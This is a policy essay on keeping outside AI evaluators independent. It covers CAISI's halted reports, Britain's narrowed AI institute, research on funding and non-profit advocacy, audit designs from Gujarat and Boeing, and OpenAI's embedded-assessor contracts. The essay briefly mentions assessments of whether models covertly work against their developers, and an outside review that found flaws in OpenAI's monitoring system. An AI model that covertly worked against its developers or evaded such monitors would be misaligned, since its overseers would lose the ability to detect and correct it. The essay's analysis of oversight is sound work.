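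The rules on public statements are a more direct restriction. When the Consortium launched in February 2024, NIST published a comment from METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, calling it "a great step towards empirical risk-mitigation and analysis". Under the 2026 terms she would have to use NIST's paragraph instead of her own words, even to praise the Consortium, and NIST has warned that it "will take appropriate action" against members who go further. Agencies often restrict publicity to stop companies from implying that the government endorses their products, but this rule also stops a safety group from telling the public that the Consortium is doing poor work.

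NIST also has sole discretion over which members join any separate groups on national security, according to PolicyRisk. Officials need to screen people for sensitive projects, but they could also leave out an awkward critic without giving a reason, and the critic would struggle to prove why.

### CAISI's directors and its missing reports

In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, to resign days after he started. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, his former employer, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* story.

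Burns would have been testing his former employer's models, which was a legitimate concern. But his career was already known when he got the job, and the White House could have objected before he started or asked him to stay out of decisions about Anthropic. Removing him after a few days looks more like a political dispute than an ordinary conflict-of-interest check, though officials have not fully explained it. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director, according to the Associated Press.

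CAISI stopped publishing between the two departures. According to Hindustan Times, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop releasing its assessments while the administration implemented a new executive order. They also told it to remove its May announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. CAISI kept evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

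The halt sounded temporary, but five months later CAISI still wasn't publishing. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, and instead talked about its new Super Intelligence Force and a risk report that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

Security can justify keeping some results private, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. But when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, restructured CAISI in 2025, he gave it *unclassified* evaluations of dangers such as cyberattack, according to a briefing by the House Science Committee (2026). CAISI could normally publish a model's score and leave out the method. America's road safety agency does something similar, as the Associated Press pointed out. It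 crash-tests cars with dummies and publishes the data.

Publishing also makes political slant easier to spot. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were weaker and less secure than American ones. That conclusion suited the administration, but it could still be correct, and outside researchers could examine how CAISI had reached it. They can't do that with a result that stays inside the government. The halt affects the non-profits too, because a group that has lent CAISI a private test now depends on officials to tell it the results.

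It is less clear whom the halt was meant to help. Some critics told the Associated Press they feared the government would soften findings to please the technology industry. The reporting from June instead describes a dispute over how much security should count in model evaluations. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted it to count for more, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation. OpenAI took CAISI's side and asked the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. If AI companies had been behind the halt, OpenAI, the largest of them, would have had little reason to lobby for the centre.

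### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October 2026, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. CNA's summary of the story adds that six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to help manage the centre. The invitation came around the time Burns lost his job. The three officials were to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

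A White House official told The Information that the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Independent evidence supports this. In June some officials complained that the executive order had directed a new group to do work CAISI was already doing, and a White House memo on national security left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. A centre that tests models is not much use if it has no part in the decisions about them, and moving its leaders could fix that.

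Some people argued to the Associated Press that moving closer to the president could also bring CAISI more money and attention. The argument about attention is fairly strong, because the White House had largely bypassed the centre when it dealt with Anthropic's Mythos. The argument about money is weaker, because the White House had already asked Congress to nearly triple CAISI's budget while the centre still reported to Commerce.

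The main argument against the move is that advisers who want a particular decision would manage the people who supply the evidence for it. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model is much better than expected at attacking banks, and the president has just promised not to slow AI down. CAISI's staff might soften the wording of the finding before anyone asks them to. An informal arrangement makes this worse, because there may be no written order for Congress to request.

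Even so, the move can't have caused the loss of the public reports. White House officials had stopped them months earlier, while CAISI was still a normal part of the Commerce Department, so its place there gave it little protection. Britain's experience also suggests that an institute can sit near the head of government and keep publishing. Three months after ministers announced its move to the prime minister's office, the British institute published its investigation of Mythos 5, which was unflattering to the institute.

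### Britain's change from safety to security

The British government changed its institute's remit and name in February 2025. The institute had previously given some attention to social risks such as misinformation and bias, as well as to weapons and loss of control, according to Fortune (2025). DSIT announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks, UKTN (2025) reported.

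Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing" and accused DSIT of downgrading its standards. Other experts worried that the government was turning from safety towards national security, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. They were right that the institute had narrowed its remit. Someone refused a benefit by a biased algorithm could no longer expect the government's main AI testing body to study the problem.

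*Position* (2026), a paper about checking the safety claims made for AI, makes a broader but less convincing criticism. It treats the British and American renamings as part of the same shift in public debate away from testing for catastrophic risks before release, though it accepts that each had its own cause. That is a fair description of the names, but not of the British institute's work, because the institute kept its testing for catastrophic risks and dropped its work on bias.

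The AI Security Institute also kept studying some effects on ordinary users. In June 2026 it released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech. A month earlier it had published work on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

The institute's contractors probably noticed little difference, since none of DSIT's known contracts from the first year was specifically for research on bias. Safety groups may even have done better after the institute dropped "safety" from its name, because the Alignment Project opened that summer with far more money than the earlier grant schemes. The UK government announced it as a project on "safety, security, and human control", with civil society among the partners.

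Groups with other interests lost out. A group like the Collective Intelligence Project, whose founders had worked on AI's social effects for the Taskforce, would have had less to offer the renamed institute. The government changed which subjects it would pay for, and so which experts it was likely to hear from, without having to persuade anyone to change a finding.

Ministers could do this easily because Parliament had never set the institute's remit in law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, counts two changes to the institute's mandate in its first 15 months and argues that the second gave affected people fewer chances to challenge its work. A future minister could use the same freedom to return bias to the remit. But a group can't rely on a remit that may last less than a year when it is deciding whether to hire three specialists.

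### Does public money silence non-profits?

Political scientists and sociologists have mostly studied this question in charities that run services. *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (2004), by Mark Chaves, Laura Stephens and Joseph Galaskiewicz, tested the common fear that it does. It used a national survey of more than 1,200 American religious congregations, some of which received public money for social services, and a study that followed a sample of non-profits in Minneapolis and St Paul over time. Following the same organisations helps to show whether grants encourage lobbying or whether charities that already lobby are better at winning grants.

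Chaves and his colleagues found no sign that public money suppressed political activity. Depending on the measure, funded organisations were about as active as others or more active. One likely explanation is that a charity with a government grant has more to lobby for. Its managers also meet officials often and learn how decisions are made.

The study measured whether organisations took part in politics, not what they said or left out. A charity that stopped criticising a minister and started asking her for a bigger budget could look just as active as before. The study also couldn't randomly assign funding, so the charities that took public money may have been those already most comfortable working with the government.

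Later studies are mixed but do not overturn the result. In *Public Funding and Its Impact on Civic Advocacy* (2015), Michaela Neumayr, Ulrike Schneider and Michael Meyer found no evidence that public money reduced advocacy by Austrian non-profits. But Hillel Schmid, Michal Bar and Ronit Nirel (2008) found that organisations in Israel were less politically active the more they depended on money from local authorities. This may be because a local authority can be the only possible buyer of a charity's services in its town.

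Jennifer Mosley's *Keeping the Lights On* (2012) looked at what charities lobby for. She interviewed managers of American organisations that help homeless people and found that government funding gave them a strong reason to engage with officials. But they often used that access to protect their funding and their relationship with the funder, and they preferred to work directly with officials. This is close to co-optation, and a study that only counted meetings or letters would miss it.

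Researchers can document a group's fear of losing government money much more easily than its silence. Sarah Maddison, Richard Denniss and Clive Hamilton surveyed Australian non-governmental organisations for *Silencing Dissent* (2004), and a large majority believed that groups that spoke out risked losing government funding. That belief might make a group more careful even if no minister had ever cut a critic's grant. But people who feel threatened may be more likely to answer such surveys, and this one didn't measure what the groups would have said with other funding.

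So research doesn't support the general claim that public money silences non-profits. It does suggest looking out for AI safety groups that have only one likely funder, and for those that still talk to government often but mostly about their own programmes.

### Why a testing contract may be different

An AI evaluator's most damaging criticism is often a test result that the government has paid for, whereas a homeless shelter can criticise housing policy separately from the beds it is funded to provide. If the evaluator's contract lets the ministry decide whether to publish, the ministry can withhold the result without threatening anyone's funding. The evaluator could then be free to campaign on AI policy but unable to reveal the test result that would change people's minds.

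Contracts can restrict general criticism too. In 2018 *The Times* reported that at least 22 organisations running British employment schemes, including charities, had signed contracts that required them not to attract adverse publicity to the work and pensions secretary. The department replied that such clauses were standard and did not stop anyone from criticising it. Even if the department would have tolerated criticism, a charity's lawyer might have advised against risking it. No British contract with an AI safety group is known to contain a similar clause, but most of those contracts' terms are not public.

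Research on commissioned studies is probably a better guide to this work than research on charities. For *Evaluation Under Contract* (2014), the GV314 Group at the London School of Economics surveyed academics who had evaluated policies for the British government. The survey found that officials did press researchers to produce politically useful reports, but that this pressure had limits. Academics usually have a university salary and a reputation outside government to protect, while an evaluator with one big contract may have neither.

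Secrecy makes the pressure harder to detect. Journalists can compare the dates of an openly critical charity's criticism and a ministry's cut to its grant. But if the ministry withholds a secret test result, the evaluator may not be allowed to say that the result exists, so its public record would look the same whether it had found nothing or something terrible.

Dependence on one funder is easier to measure. As a rough guide, the share of its income that a group can expect to lose by criticising a ministry is

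*L* = *p* × *s* × (1 − *r*),

where *s* is the share of its income that comes from the ministry, *p* is the probability that criticism will cost it that money, and *r* is the fraction it could replace from elsewhere. Suppose that Lantern, the invented evaluator, gets 80 per cent of its income from the ministry, sees a one in five chance of losing it and could replace a quarter. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 12 per cent of its income. A group that gets only 5 per cent from the ministry, with the same chances, would expect to lose 0.75 per cent.

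The second group is more like METR. CAISI has little money to withhold from METR, but it can withhold access to officials and a place in its projects, which the sum doesn't include. The British institute has both financial and non-financial leverage over a small supplier, particularly one that hopes to win the next contract.

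## Which rules keep an outside evaluator independent when the state relies on it?

A government that relies on an outside evaluator's report needs to know who picked the evaluator, who paid for the work and who could cut text from the report. Under the main American schemes so far, the AI developer usually picks and pays the evaluator. Research on auditors in other industries suggests that this is a poor arrangement and offers some ideas for improving it.

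### The White House Accord and the audit bills

On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The commitments are voluntary, though President Trump called them "morally binding". Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, even one it already does business with, as Anthropic did when it picked Accenture. Each company also decides what to share with the government.

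Legislators have proposed firmer rules. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. In that first version, developers could choose whether to seek a certificate and which body to ask. A certified developer would have had a stronger defence if someone sued it over harm from its model, so developers would have had a reason to seek certification and to choose the most lenient certifier. The attorney general could have withdrawn a lax certifier's status, but only if someone had noticed the problem.

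AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a lighter approach, with a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A client would have learned from the register that an auditor existed and had agreed to some rules of conduct, but not whether the auditor was competent.

The most detailed federal proposal is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, which six House members from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), an under secretary of commerce would license private "independent verification organizations". The very largest developers would have to retain one to continuously assess their governance, monitoring and safety measures, and would also have to report safety incidents. State attorneys general could ask to receive those reports.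 The bill's sponsors want one set of national standards to replace differing state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), so the act could displace schemes like California's.

| Scheme | Who chooses the evaluator | Who approves evaluators | Who pays | What the government sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | Nobody | Presumably the company | Whatever the company shares |
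| SB 813 (2025 version) | The developer | The attorney general | Presumably the developer | Yearly reports from certifiers |
| AB 1405 (2025 version) | The company under audit | Nobody, though the state keeps a register | Presumably the company | The register and complaints about auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The Commerce Department | Presumably the developer | Incident reports and published safety frameworks |

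Verifiers compete to please developers when developers choose them, though supporters of the FRONTIER Act expect competition to keep verifiers honest. Fathom (2026), which lobbies for this model, welcomed the government's power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". The threat of losing a licence discourages lenient work only if someone can detect it before a disaster, which is hard when the harms are rare. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make a company fix gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Without them, a company might leave a serious weakness unfixed even after a verifier honestly reports it.

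OpenAI is the industry's largest customer for such audits. One of its senior executives endorsed compulsory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The endorsement could mean that OpenAI takes the idea seriously, or that it expects to be comfortable with auditors it can choose.

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 covers access more fully. It would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they needed, and independent auditors would check that a developer met federal standards before it released a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The framework is only an outline, and senators left for the election recess without advancing a broad AI bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that only a legal mandate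 of this kind, including rules on how extensive an evaluation must be, would change the balance of power between evaluators and companies.

### What OpenAI's four agreements allow

OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors show what an evaluator can get without such a mandate. OpenAI announced them on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. To find out whether OpenAI is keeping its side of the accord, the government will have to rely largely on these contracts.

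Two of the assessors, Apollo Research and METR, have already appeared as government partners. Transluce is a non-profit that examines AI systems and the tests companies run on them. Goodfire is a start-up that studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

| Assessor | Length | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with six staff | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports, after redaction |
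| METR | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Not announced | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Lessons as the work goes on, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

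Goodfire's agreement looks more like consultancy than auditing. The blogger thezvi, who gives the fullest account of the terms, compares it to contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has an unusually large conflict of interest.

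Apollo has published the most about its terms. OpenAI will give it relevant code and data and records of training runs, and let it question unfinished models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This access covers only the claims, models and periods the two sides have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has promised not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

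OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

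A rule on attestation (formal confirmation by OpenAI) limits what Apollo can do with these conversations. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI's monitoring software was off for a week in August, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, such as from the software's logs. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also means that an employee's account of something that left no records will probably never reach the public.

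Under the redaction clause, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not ask for a removal because a finding makes OpenAI look bad, but a damaging fact about an unreleased model is usually confidential too. Apollo's best protection is its right to explain publicly how redactions and missing access affect its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot.

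These terms on publication are better than OpenAI's earlier ones. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI said that it required its approval before test results were released and kept the final say over the safety reports it published with its models. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. That summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report on their work, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

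Companies other than OpenAI also control which facts an evaluator can publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR gave each company a private report and let the company approve which non-public information could appear in the industry-wide report.

But the November agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators on 12 September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team.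 Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, but the assessors' own announcements support most of the criticism. thezvi points out that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which may be the most important gap for a government.

Apollo had set itself a higher standard on 29 September, when it argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers need access equivalent to an employee's, because tests of finished models couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack. Seven weeks later it accepted much less access. By December it was saying that the limits were too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and its head of research complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI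 Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It is a point in the contract's favour that Apollo can complain while the work is under way.

OpenAI has some good reasons for caution. As it told reporters, there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation yet, and AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. OpenAI also faces a lawsuit from California's attorney general over incidents like the Hugging Face attack, so its lawyers have an interest in what outsiders publish. These reasons explain the terms but don't make the resulting reports more complete.

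### The staff who talked to evaluators

Six weeks before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a case that bears directly on the rules for employees. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that managers told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and that "nothing was put in writing" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

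OpenAI said it had found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that there was also "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their public letter described. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and repeated that it would bring in outside assessors. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't explain what the breach of trust was.

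Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence that could settle it is in OpenAI's files. The effect on other employees may be the same either way. An engineer who has seen three colleagues leave this way will hesitate to tell an assessor anything awkward, even if all three broke the rules. OpenAI's list of approved employees may help a little, since the people on it at least know they have permission to talk.

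A law could go further by protecting any employee who answers an authorised evaluator's question truthfully. California's SB 53 protects staff who warn of catastrophic risks, but a routine answer about how a monitor works may not count as a warning.

### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to organise audits comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI company would under the accord.

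Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 factories and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran for two years. The others kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
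2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, whatever they reported.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the engineers' figures earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to wrongly report that a factory complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that incentives caused the false reports more than incompetence did.

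The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much factories differ from each other), and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. They had good reason to, because the regulator could fine or close a factory. An AI company that received a bad report under the voluntary accord would not face that threat.

The researchers tested the changes mainly as a package, so the trial can't show precisely how much each one contributed. That matters for AI because some of the changes would be much easier to copy there than others.

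A central fund is the easiest rule to adopt. The Commerce Department could charge each large developer a fee and pay the verifiers itself. But METR already refuses money from AI companies and depends on them for access instead, and a fund wouldn't remove that dependence. For a group like METR, the equivalent of Gujarat's fund would be a legal right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw.

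Random assignment is the hardest rule to copy for AI. Gujarat had enough auditors who could all measure the same pollutants, but AI has few evaluators, and an expert on viruses can't easily replace an expert on deception. An official could instead draw up a shortlist for each subject, remove the groups with conflicts of interest and choose from the rest. If only one group remained, the official could at least stop the developer from vetoing members of the group's team.

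Repeat checks would work well for tests with a definite score. Britain's AI Security Institute or CAISI could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests, provided that it had the same version of the model. If it repeats a fraction *q* of the tests, and the evaluator has falsified *n* results, the chance of finding at least one false result is about

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a government repeats one in five of an evaluator's tests, it has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a single false result. If there are three false results, it has a 49 per cent chance of exposing at least one, and if there are ten, the chance is 89 per cent. It can therefore catch an evaluator that routinely slants its results without repeating every test. It would have more trouble catching one that never ran a test likely to produce an unwelcome result. A second opinion on a broad judgement such as "the monitoring is adequate"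 might also differ from the first without either evaluator being dishonest.

Bonuses for accuracy only make sense where a later measurement can show who was right. An evaluator could earn one for correctly predicting whether a model can complete a certain cyberattack, but not for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because that estimate couldn't be checked, at least not in time for the bonus to be of any use.

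### America's federally funded research centres

The United States has long used a more permanent arrangement, the federally funded research and development centre, for experts who need to see both state and commercial secrets. These centres are private bodies, often run by a non-profit or a university, that do long-term work for a government sponsor. RAND runs several, mostly for the armed forces.

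Federal procurement rules give such a centre more access to sensitive government and company data than an ordinary contractor gets. In exchange, it must act in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its special access to compete with private firms, and can't normally bid against them for other federal work. Each sponsoring agreement lasts up to five years, and before renewing the agreement, the agency must review whether it still needs the centre.

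Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave the director of the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence agency, power both to set the classified standard for dangerous cyber abilities and to decide which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argues that nobody outside the agency would catch its mistakes, and proposes using existing centres of this kind, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, though the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts.

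This model protects a centre well from pressure by companies but poorly from pressure by the state. A centre gets nearly all its income from its sponsor, so it has far more to lose than a group like METR if it angers officials. A five-year agreement reduces the danger, since a minister can't quietly drop the centre at short notice, but the sponsor also decides whether to renew the agreement. The sponsor gets full disclosure but the public doesn't, because much of the work stays classified.

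The rules also don't cover everything a centre's parent organisation does. RAND was able to accept millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and advise on President Biden's order because it also does research outside its centres. A government that wanted METR or SecureBio to run a centre would have to decide whether the restrictions should apply to the whole organisation. A small group would probably find it hard to keep two sets of staff apart.

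### What happened when Boeing checked its own aircraft

American aviation shows the risks of letting a company's own employees act for the state. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on private experts for decades to approve parts of aircraft designs. From 2009 it let Boeing run its own unit to do this. Boeing selected, managed and paid the employees in the unit, who checked designs on the FAA's behalf.

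The unit worked on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials hadn't fully understood the change.

An investigation published by the House of Representatives' transportation committee in 2020 found cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about a problem and didn't tell the agency, even though they had the right expertise and full access to the aircraft. Those are the two things AI evaluators most often ask for. The committee also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of the employees in this role who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

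Some delegation can still be justified. Flying became remarkably safe during the same decades, and the FAA could hardly have inspected everything itself. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress chose to repair the system with a law passed in December 2020. The law gave the FAA a say over who joins the company units that do delegated work, banned companies from interfering with that work and protected unit members' right to talk directly to the agency. It also limited delegation of new safety-critical features until FAA staff had examined them.

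Embedded AI evaluators are in a better position than Boeing's unit was, because they don't work for the company they evaluate. But OpenAI can influence which assessors and witnesses are chosen and what evidence the public report includes, and it isn't clear that the assessors are allowed to report a problem directly to the government. With few changes, the 2020 reforms would have officials approve the team, let assessors contact CAISI without asking OpenAI first, and have CAISI's own staff examine any truly new kind of danger before leaving it to others.

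### Matching safeguards to the routes of capture

A company may influence the state through an evaluator, donors may influence it through the groups they fund, and the state may influence the groups it pays. No single rule blocks all three routes, and some rules that make one harder make another easier.

| Safeguard | Route it mainly blocks | How it helps | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled payment | Company to state | The developer can't reward or punish an evaluator through fees | Doesn't secure access to models; gives power to whoever runs the fund |
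| Assigned evaluators | Company to state | The developer can't shop for a lenient evaluator | Few groups qualify; officials could pass over critics |
| Publication rights | Company to state, and state to groups | Neither can easily bury a finding | Secrets may leak, and companies may share less |
| Disclosure | All three, but weakly | Readers can look harder at a report when they know about a tie | The incentive remains; takes time and some privacy |
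| Recusal | Company to state, and donors to state | A person with a tie takes no part in the decision | Removes scarce experts |
| Cooling-off period | Company to state | Makes a future job a weaker reward | Deters recruits, or requires pay during the wait |
| Several funders | Donors to state, and state to groups | The group can survive the loss of one funder | More time spent on fundraising; funders may share the same views |

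Pooled payment and assignment have the best experimental support of the safeguards, but they move power from the company to the state. If the same officials run the fund, choose the evaluators and control publication, they can deny a critic money and work without threatening it. Canada's use of CIFAR, a charity, to choose researchers suggests one remedy. A body outside the ministry could hold the money and assign the work, while officials set the questions.

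Disclosing possible conflicts of interest is easy, and evaluators already do some of it. METR has reported that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. But readers can do little with this information except trust the report slightly less. METR has since adopted a policy of weighing a person's skills against their possible bias, which is sensible but leaves METR to judge its own staff. When a government will rely on a report, an official should make that judgment.

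Divestment protects independence better than disclosure when the tie is financial, as it did in Ian Hogarth's case. Personal ties such as marriage and friendship can't be divested, so they require recusal. In a small field, that can exclude a large share of the experts. If eight people in the country can judge a certain danger and three have close ties to the developer, recusal leaves the government with five. It could reduce the loss by letting the three explain the technical evidence to the others but not write the conclusions.

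Cooling-off periods are less effective than they seem. Suppose an evaluator hopes to earn £200,000 a year more at an AI company and expects to work there until a fixed date five years from now. A one-year ban on joining the company would reduce her gain from £1 million to £800,000, which still leaves her a large reason to please it. A longer ban would work better but might deter her from becoming an evaluator at all. A more useful rule would require her to report job talks as soon as they begin and to leave the assessment at that point.

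Having several funders protects a group's income, but it doesn't broaden the advice officials get if most of those funders worry mainly about AI catastrophe. To get broader advice, the government would also need to hire people those funders don't fund.

Publication rights protect an evaluator's independence from both companies and ministers more than any other rule, but their effectiveness depends on the details. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security holes that attackers could exploit from most flaws in a model's behaviour. The developer should hear about the security holes first so that it can fix them. On the same principle, a public contract could give the developer and the ministry, say, 30 days to identify specific secrets, after which the evaluator could publish everything else and mark each omission.

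The government should also receive the uncut version. After the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood couldn't confirm that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses they found. An official with the full 61 pages could have sent someone to check.
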